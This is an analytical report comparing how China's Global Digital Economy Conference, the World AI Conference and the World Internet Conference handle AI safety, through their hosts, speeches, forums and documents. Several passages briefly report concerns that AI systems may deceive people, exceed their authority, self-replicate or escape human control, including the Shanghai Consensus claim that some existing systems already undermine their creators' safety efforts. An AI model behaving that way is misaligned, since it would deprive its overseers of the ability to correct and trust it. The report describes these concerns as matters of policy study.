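# Beijing's Global Digital Economy Conference compared with other Chinese AI governance venues

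## The Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing

The Global Digital Economy Conference (GDEC) is an annual meeting in Beijing on the digital economy, including artificial intelligence. Officials, companies and researchers also discuss AI governance there, as they do at other large Chinese conferences such as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and the Zhongguancun Forum and the BAAI Conference in Beijing.

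Chinese ministries and local governments hold such events for fairly practical reasons. The official guide to the Digital China Summit (2026), a comparable event in Fuzhou, describes it as a platform for releasing policy, displaying results, exchanging experience and finding partners. Four central agencies and Fujian province co-host it. The agencies get an audience for their policies, and the province presumably gets visitors, investors and some attention from the capital.

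Chinese conference programmes list the host (主办) separately from the organiser (承办). The host lends the event its authority, while the organiser finds the speakers and does most of the work. Huanqiu's *2025全球数字经济大会“云智算安全论坛”在京召开* (2025) lists the conference's organising committee as the host of a 2025 GDEC forum on the security of cloud and AI computing. The organisers were a standards association and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. A themed session, or sub-forum, may therefore reflect its organiser's interests more than any policy of the host.

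The word *anquan* (安全) causes more confusion, because it means both safety and security. A session on "AI anquan" may cover hacking, leaked data, forbidden content or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT uses the word for AI, networks and data, even where it argues that AI brings the harder problems.

Four signs help show how far a venue deals with AI safety. The first is what the highest-ranking speaker says about risk, which indicates how much political weight the subject carries. The second is the number of sessions on safety. A session's title may only say anquan, which can mean safety or security, so the third sign is which risks the speakers name and whether these include frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss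 of control. The fourth is the documents or tools the meeting produces, such as a standard, a test or a joint statement.

Beyond the five venues, some smaller meetings deal only with governance. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) describes one that took place in Melbourne, with universities from Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong as co-hosts. UIBE's *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* (2026) describes another, which a law school organised and a national society of internet lawyers hosted in Beijing three weeks after GDEC.

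### The hosts and their interests

GDEC began in 2021 and in its first years was mostly a domestic event focused on growth. At the 2023 opening, a deputy head of the national planning commission put China's digital economy at 50.2 trillion yuan, and a vice minister of industry promised faster development of AI, big data and connected cars. In *2023全球数字经济大会开幕*, Peng (2023) reported 110 exhibiting companies.

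The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the 2024 conference. According to the organisers' release in Kalkine Media's *2024 Global Digital Economy Conference opens in Beijing* (2024), the hosts were the Beijing municipal government and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and lead regulator of AI. Yang and Gao (2025), in *2025全球数字经济大会在京举行*, again report State Council approval and list five hosts for 2025, adding the National Data Administration, the Xinhua News Agency and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Sources differ on the 2026 hosts. UNDP (2026) names the same five, while the organisers' release, GlobeNewswire's *Multiple Major Outcomes Unveiled at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists eight, adding the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), the World Data Organization and an alliance of cities that Beijing set up.

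Beijing has the most obvious stake in the conference. Yin Li, the city's Communist Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, said at the 2025 opening that Beijing meant to become a "global pacesetter in the digital economy", according to Beijing Daily's *Yin Yong Presides over the Opening Ceremony* (2025). The conference also lets the city report progress every year. In 2026 a city official claimed a lead in the "token industry", which is named after the small units of text that language models process. In a fairly typical announcement for the conference, a development zone in the south-east of the city said that its "token factory" now produces more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing banks on high-tech for global digital edge* (2026).

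The CAC appears at GDEC more as a promoter than as a regulator. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, pledged support for Beijing's ambitions at both the 2024 and 2025 openings. At the 2026 opening, the CAC and the ministries of culture and commerce launched a drive to make digital services easier for foreign visitors to use. GDEC also showcases the Beijing pilot zone of the National Data Administration, which runs China's policy of treating data as an economic resource. In 2026 the administration's head, Liu Liehong, described the zone's results as experience that others could copy.

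Xinhua's interest is partly editorial. Its president, Fu Hua, promised in 2025 to publicise China's progress with digital-friendly cities and to research them as a think tank. Xinhua, one of GDEC's hosts, also produces much of the event's English-language coverage. UNDP gets a place to carry out projects. On the second day of the 2026 edition, it was due to open an Innovation Lab with Beijing and its Daxing district to run pilot schemes and applied research. UNDP presents the lab as a way to use the conference's international reach for work on the UN's development goals.

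### The edition of July 2026

The 2026 conference ran from 2 to 5 July at the China National Convention Center, under the theme "Building a digital-friendly city: Inclusive Intelligence, Borderless Connectivity". "Digital-friendly" is Beijing's own phrase, which the city introduced as a guideline in 2025. It means roughly that residents, small firms and people who struggle with technology should all be able to benefit.

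The organisers simplified the format by cutting the number of main forums, besides the opening ceremony, from six in 2025 to one in 2026, the "Global Dialogue on Digital-Friendly Cities". According to their advance release in Daily News, *Global Digital Economy Conference 2026 to Present a "Digital Feast"* (2026), they also planned more than 50 thematic forums on two tracks, "Industrial Digitalization" and "AI+". Yang and Zhang reported 46 forums for 2025 in *Beijing hosts 2025 digital economy conference* (2025). A trade expo ran alongside the forums, and the public could tour robot factories.

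GDEC's organisers also fold existing events into it, as they did in 2026 with a Beijing conference on digital talent, and put its name on meetings elsewhere. One of these, in Xiong'an, the new city that the central government is building south of Beijing, drew over 600 guests, according to Dataxet's *2026 Global Digital Economy Conference Xiongan Future Digital Intelligence Forum Held* (2026). The conference is hard to measure because a forum may carry the GDEC name and have little to do with the people on the main stage in July.

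Yin Li was the most senior Chinese politician to speak at the opening. The CAC sent a deputy director, Wang Jingtao, although its head had spoken in the two previous years. UNDP sent its Associate Administrator, Haoliang Xu, who is more senior than the China representative who spoke in 2025. Xinhua's *2026 Global Digital Economy Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2026) lists minister-level officials from Kazakhstan, Colombia and Chad. None of these countries is home to a leading AI developer, and such governments probably attend for technology and investment. Pakistan clearly had this motive in 2024. Its minister of state for information technology spoke at the opening, and the Pakistani IT companies taking part all expected to sign cooperation agreements, the Associated Press of Pakistan (2024) reported.

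Attendance figures come from the organisers. They claim a total of more than 10,000 companies and 150,000 participants for all editions since 2021, from over 200 "countries and international organizations", a category so loose that the number is hard to interpret. For 2025 they counted about 300 foreign guests from more than 50 countries and organisations. Before the 2026 edition they promised nearly 40 high-level delegations and over 1,000 distinguished guests. The foreign presence may not have grown since 2025, though the figures are not directly comparable.

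### The Cities Alliance and its publications

The Global Digital Economy Cities Alliance, also called DEC40, is the main feature that distinguishes GDEC from an ordinary trade conference. Beijing proposed a partnership of digital economy cities at the 2023 conference, agreed on six action plans with the first members in 2024, and founded the Alliance with more than 40 partner cities at the opening of the July 2025 conference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Trade Centre and the UN's training institute supported the Alliance. Francis Gurry, a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, chairs it.

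The Alliance is a non-profit organisation whose core members are cities, but companies and research institutes can also take part. In October 2025 it held a meeting on cities and industry with UNIDO in Xi'an, its first joint meeting with an international body. *Eleven Chinese, Swiss firms join DEC40* (Yang, 2026) reports that eleven Chinese and Swiss companies joined at the UN's Geneva seat in March 2026. Beijing also planned a Geneva office for the Alliance and, for the first time, a parallel GDEC venue at UN headquarters, according to *2026 Global Digital Economy Conference to Grandly Open in July* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

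The Alliance lists AI ethics among its topics, alongside digital infrastructure, cross-border data and smart-city applications, but publishes little about it. At the 2026 opening, Gurry presented the Global Digital Economy Cities Report, which Zhang (2026) describes in a newspaper special. The report compares 24 cities on six capabilities, from digital infrastructure to low-carbon development, with residents' experience as a seventh measure. It sorts the cities into six types without ranking them. Beijing, London, Singapore, Tokyo and New York make up the type that leads on all factors, while Amsterdam and Helsinki are among the cities whose strength is people-centred governance. The report includes cybersecurity among six priorities for a digital-friendly city, and "security governance" and ethical responsibility among the challenges up to 2030. These are municipal concerns, and Zhang's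 account does not mention the dangers of the most capable models.

The second publication is a casebook, which the Alliance issued with the ITU and the International Trade Centre. They chose 13 "lighthouse cases" from over 300 candidates, including Jakarta's city-services app, a firefighting system in Istanbul and a Chinese company's smart prosthetics. At the main forum, UNDP and its partners released a third document, the Global Digital-Friendly City Evaluation Guidelines, which cities can use to measure their progress. GDEC is therefore productive in terms of documents and tools. A mayor's office could use all three documents, but a team testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities would find little in them.

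### What the leading speakers said about risk

Reports of Yin Li's 2026 speech don't mention the risks of AI. He spoke about Beijing's strengths in 6G, large language models and quantum computing, open-source cooperation, and helping the elderly benefit from digital services. He came closest to the subject in 2024, when he called for a better "regulatory mechanism of data security", in the words of Beijing Daily's *2024 Global Digital Economy Conference Commences* (2024). That call was one clause near the end of a long speech on innovation.

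Wang Jingtao, deputy head of the CAC, went further in 2026 and called for better governance of generative AI and data security (Li, 2026, *China's digital push accelerates*). He listed this alongside stronger key technologies, wider use of AI across the economy and deeper international cooperation. His request carries some weight because the CAC regulates AI in China, but he does not seem to have said which harms he had in mind.

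Experts at the conference were a little more specific, naming data security, cross-border data flows and "increasingly blurred technological boundaries" as global challenges and asking for regular multilateral dialogue about them, according to Xinhua's *As AI races ahead, China bets on a people-centered digital future* (2026). The prevailing tone was more positive. In Xinhua's closing report, *В Пекине прошла Глобальная конференция по цифровой экономике 2026 года* (2026), participants call AI a driving force of industrial change and an international public good.

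### The forum on AI applications

The forum on AI integration and application, which Zhang covers at length, was a highlight of the 2026 programme and the session where one might expect a discussion of AI safety. Its theme was AI in the real economy, and exhibitors used it to launch more than 80 technologies and products.

Much of the talk was about world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can predict what happens next. Wang Zhongyuan, president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, suggested that the next generation of these models may be the key to better robot "brains". Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor who founded the video-generation company Shengshu, argued that the hardest learning objectives lead a model to the deepest understanding, and that this is a large part of why video models have become commercially viable. Robot makers discussed their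 shortage of training data. The Beijing data exchange signed an agreement with Siemens and two other companies to supply data for world models.

The industry speakers were senior. Zhang Yutao, co-founder and chief technology officer of Moonshot AI, one of China's leading model developers, talked about engineering the "harness", the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360, said success would go to whoever is best at directing and organising AI. Executives from JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads presented their products. The guests also included founders born after 2000, for whom the organisers had arranged help with raising money and hiring.

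Nobody in Zhang's account raises safety in any sense. The account is a newspaper special meant to celebrate the conference, so it may well have left such remarks out. But the programme as Zhang describes it has no slot for them, although people from a leading laboratory and a leading research institute attended.

### The security forums

GDEC's sessions on anquan are mostly about cybersecurity. Chinese-language searches for forums on AI safety or governance at the 2023 to 2026 conferences found four, none of them from 2023, and no full programme for any year. Most of these years had more than 40 forums and the press reported on only a few, so there may well have been others.

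There is little information for 2024 beyond a forum title. Beijing Municipal Government's *Forum on International Cooperation of Digital Security* (2024) lists the forum of that name in the city's programme for the afternoon of 3 July, without speakers or an organiser.

In June 2025, a month ahead of the main event, GDEC's Main Forum on Digital Security opened together with the Beijing Cyber Security Conference, a large industry gathering. The speakers included an AI safety specialist, Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He warned that AI does not automatically become more secure as it becomes more capable, and that threats were evolving from simple to composite. Electronic Specifier's *Beijing cybersecurity conference focuses on security breakthroughs in the AI era* (2025) gives his subject as "AI security threats" and his institute's as "AI Safety", but "security"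 and "safety" are almost certainly translations of the same Chinese word. More than a dozen sub-forums followed, including one on the security of applications built on large models.

The forum on cloud and AI computing, in July 2025, was the most technical of the four. Besides the two organisers, a deputy head of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau spoke, promising policy guidance and support for the security industry. The forum focused on risks in cloud services and the software supply chain. CAICT's experts presented a report on the security of AI in the cloud and a standard for an AI "bill of materials", a list of an AI system's components that lets users check where each came from. CAICT also set up a group of companies to work on the security of large models in the cloud. The bill of materials is the closest thing to a safety tool that GDEC produced in these years, though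 it protects AI systems from tampering and does not test what they might do themselves.

The 2026 Digital Security Forum covered AI risk in the most depth. As before, it was held jointly with the Beijing Cyber Security Conference, some weeks before the main opening. It drew over 3,000 people from more than 30 countries and regions, according to *AI时代 以技术创新守护网络安全* (Li and Wu, 2026). Li and Wu name no organiser, but Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, was a prominent speaker, as he had been in 2025. Gao Lin, who heads the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, said that AI was making attacks smarter, much more efficient and far wider in scope, and that defence needed to change from its basic ideas down to its tools. The carmaker BYD's security chief said that attackers using AI can now break through a company's defences in 27 seconds, where they once needed tens of minutes.

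The forum does address frontier risk, since large cyberattacks are one form of it, but the remedies came from the security industry. Qi proposed a three-layer defence made up of AI-based products, agents to direct them and a large model on top. He added that the industry could expect new business on the scale of a hundred billion yuan. He may be right about the threat, but he has a commercial interest in the remedy. In Li and Wu's account, nobody proposes testing or limiting the models that make such attacks possible.

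The forum also discussed issues close to loss of control. Li and Wu quote a question about AI agents, which are programs that perceive, decide and act on their own. It asked who is responsible for these agents and how the law should treat one that exceeds its authority or deceives. Researchers who worry about loss of control study both behaviours. Zhao Zhiguo of the Internet Society of China answered that the country was building a governance system to cover AI from development to operation, with regulation in the lead. At a sub-forum on robots, Lu Wei of the Cyber Security Association of China said that the danger had moved from what AI systems output to what they do by themselves, and wanted protection over a robot's whole life cycle. A robot maker and Qi-Anxin offered a robot that has a verifiable identity and lets its owner trace its orders, movements and data. This would help an owner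 find out who gave a robot a bad instruction, but it would help much less if the robot's own model were the problem.

Other events in Beijing do have sessions with AI governance in the title. The city's AI industry conference in March 2026, which is separate from GDEC, included a sub-forum on "AI Security and Governance" that discussed risk prevention and industry standards, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

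## The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) deals only with AI, and AI safety is a much more established topic there than at GDEC. Shanghai first held it in 2018, a year after the central government published its first national plan for AI. It is still largely a trade show. The 2026 edition, from 17 to 20 July, closed with agreements on 32 AI projects in the city worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). But in 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance to the conference's name, and China's leaders have since used it to present their ideas on how the world should govern AI.

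### Hosts, guests and political rank

The hosts in 2025 included the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and technology, and industry, along with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, according to Shanghai Municipal Government (2025). Shanghai's leaders oversee the planning. Speakers at the 2026 opening included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). About 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the High-Level Meeting. GDEC has no foreign ministry among its hosts, which probably explains much of the difference in who attends.

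The wider audience comes mostly for business or out of curiosity. More than 1,100 companies took part in 2026. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) says the first edition had 72,000 guests, and Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* reports about 200,000 tickets for the latest one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the politicians spoke in a separate building across the street from the exhibition hall, where many of the visitors were looking at humanoid robots. Most attendees probably don't hear any of the speeches that foreign analysts study.

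Many researchers attend too. By Shanghai's count, 1,568 experts took part in 2026, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. Prominent Americans have become rarer. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) points out that Elon Musk and former Google head Eric Schmidt spoke at earlier editions but stayed away in 2026.

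The conference has risen quickly in political rank. President Xi Jinping sent a letter to the first edition saying that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics. No president or premier attended in person until 2024, when Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave the opening remarks. Li returned in 2025 with much the same message, including that humanity should always control AI, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Xi attended for the first time in July 2026.

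### What Xi said about risk

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) is mostly about growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries, but one of its four observations is about risk. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and that governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wanted to prevent abuse and malicious use. Towards the end he spoke again about risk and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

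Xi did not define inherent and secondary risks. Inherent risks are probably those that arise inside an AI system, such as when a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, while secondary risks follow from how people use it. The Chair's Statement, which China issued on the day of the speech, supports this reading. Its passage on AI agents uses the same pair of Chinese words, one for the safety built into an agent and the other for the risks of applying it.

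Xi's mention of loss of control was his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina. He had raised a similar alarm in January 2026, but about future technologies in general and at a closed Politburo study session. At WAIC he spoke publicly to foreign governments. Press reports on GDEC, held two weeks earlier, mentioned no remarks about the risks of AI by its most senior speaker.

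Still, Xi was brief, naming no weapon or type of attack and proposing no test for models to pass before release. In the same passage he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others, presumably referring to American technology restrictions. He gave figures only for development: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

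### The documents of 2026

The Chair's Statement is more detailed. The host normally issues this kind of document in its own name, without signatures, so it reflects China's aims more than its guests' agreement. Four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* deal mainly with safety. One repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, and adds that regulators should sort AI systems into tiers by risk.

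The other three go beyond the speech. The drafters warn that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. They want the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently, fit large language models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. They propose clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and ways to trace their behaviour and raise alerts. They also want countries to work together against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI, and to set up crisis management "on a global scale".

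The statement addresses frontier risk in most respects, covering large cyberattacks, malicious use and human control. It omits biological and chemical weapons, and it includes neither a way to check whether a company's guardrails work nor a threshold at which a developer should stop.

The most tangible result of the week was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that Li Qiang had proposed at the 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the body is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its stated aim is to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries by helping poor countries with innovation, application and governance. Its principles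 include equality, sovereignty and respect for the UN Charter. The Chair's Statement lists no safety task for it, although "governance" could come to include one. Thome notes that little else is known about it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina that she would want a broader range of countries to join before she believed it had real traction.

The central government released two further documents around the conference. The NDRC and other departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The plan is mainly for spreading the technology.

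The CAC, which has its own conference at Wuzhen, released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. The subject is closely related to loss of control, since agents act without a person approving each step. But Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, discusses the initiative as diplomacy. She highlights a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which would let each country regulate agents in its own way. She does not report any safety requirements.

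Speakers at the smaller sessions were more concrete about agents. Sacks heard some ask whether an agent should have legal status and liability, and whether every humanoid robot should carry an identity number from the factory to the end of its life so that the authorities could monitor it. Others asked which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. GDEC's security forum had covered some of the same questions that summer, but WAIC adds a set of official texts that touch on them.

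### The plan, the plenary and the company commitments of 2025

On some points, the 2025 edition produced more for safety than the grander 2026 edition. Its main document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, has 13 proposals for international cooperation. They include risk assessments, emergency response, and shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept. Governments would also exchange information on threats. The plan provides for safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source AI, and for more funding for research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. None of the points in the 2026 statement is as practical as the shared testing platforms.

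The 2025 conference was also the first to hold a plenary session on safety, a three-hour event titled "Development and Safety". The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised it. CnAISDA is a coalition of leading institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain and other countries. Huo Fupeng, an NDRC official, told the audience that the founding institutions had acted "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

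Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned the plenary that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His warning matters more than most because CAICT tests AI systems, drafts standards and advises the government. At GDEC the same month, CAICT's experts had concentrated on cloud security, probably because the audience was different.

CnAISDA used the plenary to release an updated version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies first made in December 2024. Signatories promise to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The update added a promise to take part in international discussions on safety, and widened the commitment on frontier research to include preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. Five more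 companies signed, including Qi-Anxin, the security company familiar from GDEC, bringing the total to 22.

The commitments are rather weak. The text does not define frontier risks, and the revision dropped an earlier reference to agents and robots. CAICT's website for the scheme summarises 43 practices that companies follow, but Concordia AI found these summaries generic and of little help in judging any single company.

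That week, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, separately published a much more specific framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI. It sets out red lines that a model must not cross, and earlier warning signs, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control. In an accompanying report, researchers tested 18 leading models against these limits. GDEC has produced nothing similar, though the framework is only guidance that developers can ignore.

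### How many forums deal with safety

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2024 and 16, out of more than 100, in 2025. The subject took up roughly the same amount of the programme in both years, even though it gained a plenary. The category is broad, because a governance session may be about trade, ethics or access to computing power. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, when the total number of forums rose to nearly 160.

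Available information on the 2026 programme suggests that safety remained prominent. Sixth Tone reported that it featured throughout the conference, from the opening ceremony to the specialist forums. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance held one of these forums on 18 July with two partners, one linked to the United Nations University. The forum drew more than 300 people, according to the institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

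### Independent experts and the conference week

WAIC brings foreign safety researchers and Chinese officials to the same city, and independent organisations plan events around it. Concordia AI has run a forum inside the conference every year since 2024. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the first one, where Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, proposed risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, suggested that developers put a tenth of their research effort into safety. Concordia AI reported that Chinese and American researchers on one panel agreed that existing methods of alignment, meaning training a model to act as people intend, could not ensure that models are safe.

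The 2026 version was the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Bengio took part again, as did Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that they discussed the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Self-improvement had also come up on the main stage in 2025, when Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that an AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond what humans can predict or control.

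Concordia AI also used the 2026 conference to launch the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which independently evaluates the safety of leading models. An August update reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These results are more specific than anything in the official documents of 2026. Concordia AI advocates for AI safety, but it bases its results on its own tests of the models.

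Some of the frankest talks take place outside the programme. In the four days before the 2025 conference, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, held its fourth meeting in Shanghai. The participants signed a "Shanghai Consensus", in which they warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control, and asked countries to agree on verifiable red lines. Participants at earlier meetings had treated such dangers as largely a matter for the future, but the signatories in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

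Hinton also met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official summaries record that both sides agreed development and safety belong together, but not which risks they discussed. The same week, Concordia AI and several universities and think tanks held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Early warning and crisis coordination were both in the Chair's Statement a year later, though the workshop may not be the reason, since the 2025 Action Plan already included emergency response.

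### The dispute over the leaders' motives

Specialists disagree about how much the new language on safety means, and Arcesati is doubtful. She points out in DigiChina that the word "controllable" has been common in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A day before Xi spoke, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control also included preserving human judgement and power. Most safety researchers have a narrower idea in mind: keeping a very capable system from acting against its makers' intentions. Arcesati allows that "inherent risks" may reflect worries about flaws in the models themselves, but she thinks it unclear whether China's leaders share the researchers' concern about alignment.

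Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in how Chinese leaders discuss safety. They used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it in passing with other topics, she argues, but Xi gave it a prominent place and had done something similar at a national science conference a few days before. She attributes the shift to Chinese models having caught up. While they lagged, the dangers of the most capable systems seemed remote, and rules on applications seemed enough. In her view, a country near the frontier that wants to lead internationally has to engage with what others fear.

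The two are closer than they first appear, because Lu also leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic and writes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Her explanation would also fit a government that cares mostly about its reputation. The attention to loss of control is plainly new, but Xi was speaking to foreign leaders on the day China founded an organisation to attract them, so the speech is poor evidence of what he privately believes. Sacks and the technology analyst Paul Triolo argue on the Sinica Podcast that domestic reasons for his appearance mattered as much as geopolitical ones, which makes his motives even harder to judge.

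Concordia AI had reservations about the 2025 Action Plan, which the conference issued under its own name, because the plan named no government body to carry it out and had no clear mechanism for doing so. The Chair's Statement has the same weakness, since it contains requests to companies and countries but gives no agency the job of following them up.

Schaefer instead expects action at home, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, even though Xi renewed his support for open source. Arcesati would want to know whether any such tightening comes with more technical safety research or only with closer supervision of the industry. Some early signs favour Lu's reading. Concordia AI reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was flagging both loss of control and AI's biological risks, which were not in the July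 statement.

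## The World Internet Conference at Wuzhen

The World Internet Conference (WIC) began in 2014 as an annual summit in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Since July 2022 it has also been an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. The Wuzhen Summit is still the main event, but the organisation also holds a regional summit in Hong Kong and runs an expert committee on AI. WIC's most serious work on frontier risk comes from that committee, and little of it is presented on the summit's main stage.

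### The organisation and the regulator

Six bodies founded the organisation, according to China Daily (2025): the GSMA (which represents mobile operators worldwide), China's computer emergency response team (CNCERT), the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba, Tencent and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. It now has more than 240 members from nearly 50 countries and regions, according to Qiushi's *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's main theory journal. Its members are institutions, companies and individuals, whereas the members of WAICO, which China launched in Shanghai in July, are governments. Francis Gurry, one of WIC's vice-chairs, also chairs GDEC's alliance of cities.

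The CAC organises the summit, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* calls China's highest-profile forum on cyberspace governance. At GDEC the CAC is only one of several hosts. Its role at Wuzhen matters for AI policy because the CAC writes many of the rules that Chinese AI companies have to follow, including the 2023 rules on generative AI and the 2025 rules on labelling AI-made content. An idea that gains support at Wuzhen therefore does so at an event run by people who could make it binding. But the CAC also promotes other things there, above all China's view of how countries should govern the internet. The official phrase for that view, "a community with a shared future in cyberspace", was part of the summit's theme again in 2026.

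### The summit of November 2026

The latest summit ran from 2 to 5 November and drew about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). WAIC draws a much larger crowd. Wuzhen has mostly been a meeting for invited guests, and the organisers first let the public book places at some of the activities in 2026. Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote, and the other speakers at the opening included Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, and Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general. Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries discussed international cooperation and governance at a separate meeting on people-centred AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026).

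Li Qiang spoke mainly about openness, promising more open innovation, technology transfer and knowledge sharing. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that he also said China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns while opposing a "digital iron curtain". The phrase presumably refers to American technology restrictions. Neither that article nor Xinhua reports any remark by Li about the dangers of AI. He had talked about keeping AI under human control at WAIC in 2025, so his silence at Wuzhen probably has more to do with the occasion than with his views. The summit's theme was open source, and a speech praising it is an awkward place to mention that open models can't be recalled once they are released.

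Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, took a more direct question the same day about risks in the AI era, including the abuse of technology. She answered that technology should improve people's lives and not make them "subordinate" to it, then repeated Li's points on innovation and cybersecurity almost word for word.

Other speakers at the opening and the main forum said more about risk, though mostly about familiar harms. Li Junhua wanted protection for vulnerable users, reliable information and human rights. John Hoffman of the GSMA warned that AI gives fraudsters better tools. Fang Rong, who chairs the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, said that the faster AI runs, the more it needs a seat belt, according to 光明网's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026). She was referring to ZTE's own controls on data security, network protection and AI ethics throughout a product's life.

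### The sub-forums

The summit had 27 sub-forums, more than ever before. According to The Paper's *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026), ten had AI, "intelligence" or "digital intelligence" in the title and six dealt directly with governance. The number that dealt with safety may well be lower. One of the six, on AI innovation and governance, covered large models, agents and robots, and its organisers wanted agreement on how to combine development with safety. In several of the other forums, participants were more interested in whether AI will replace people at work.

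The forum on internet law treated "governance" broadly. Speakers and organisers brought up voice robots that had defrauded people of tens of millions of yuan, deepfakes, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and AI-made short dramas that reach the market before the originals they resemble. Yu Jihong, president of Beijing Normal University, asked for rules on who is responsible when an AI agent makes its own decisions, and for regulation by risk level that officials could adjust over time. A law professor from the University of Macau went furthest, saying that badly governed AI could endanger human survival, but 光明网's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026) reports no further discussion of the point.

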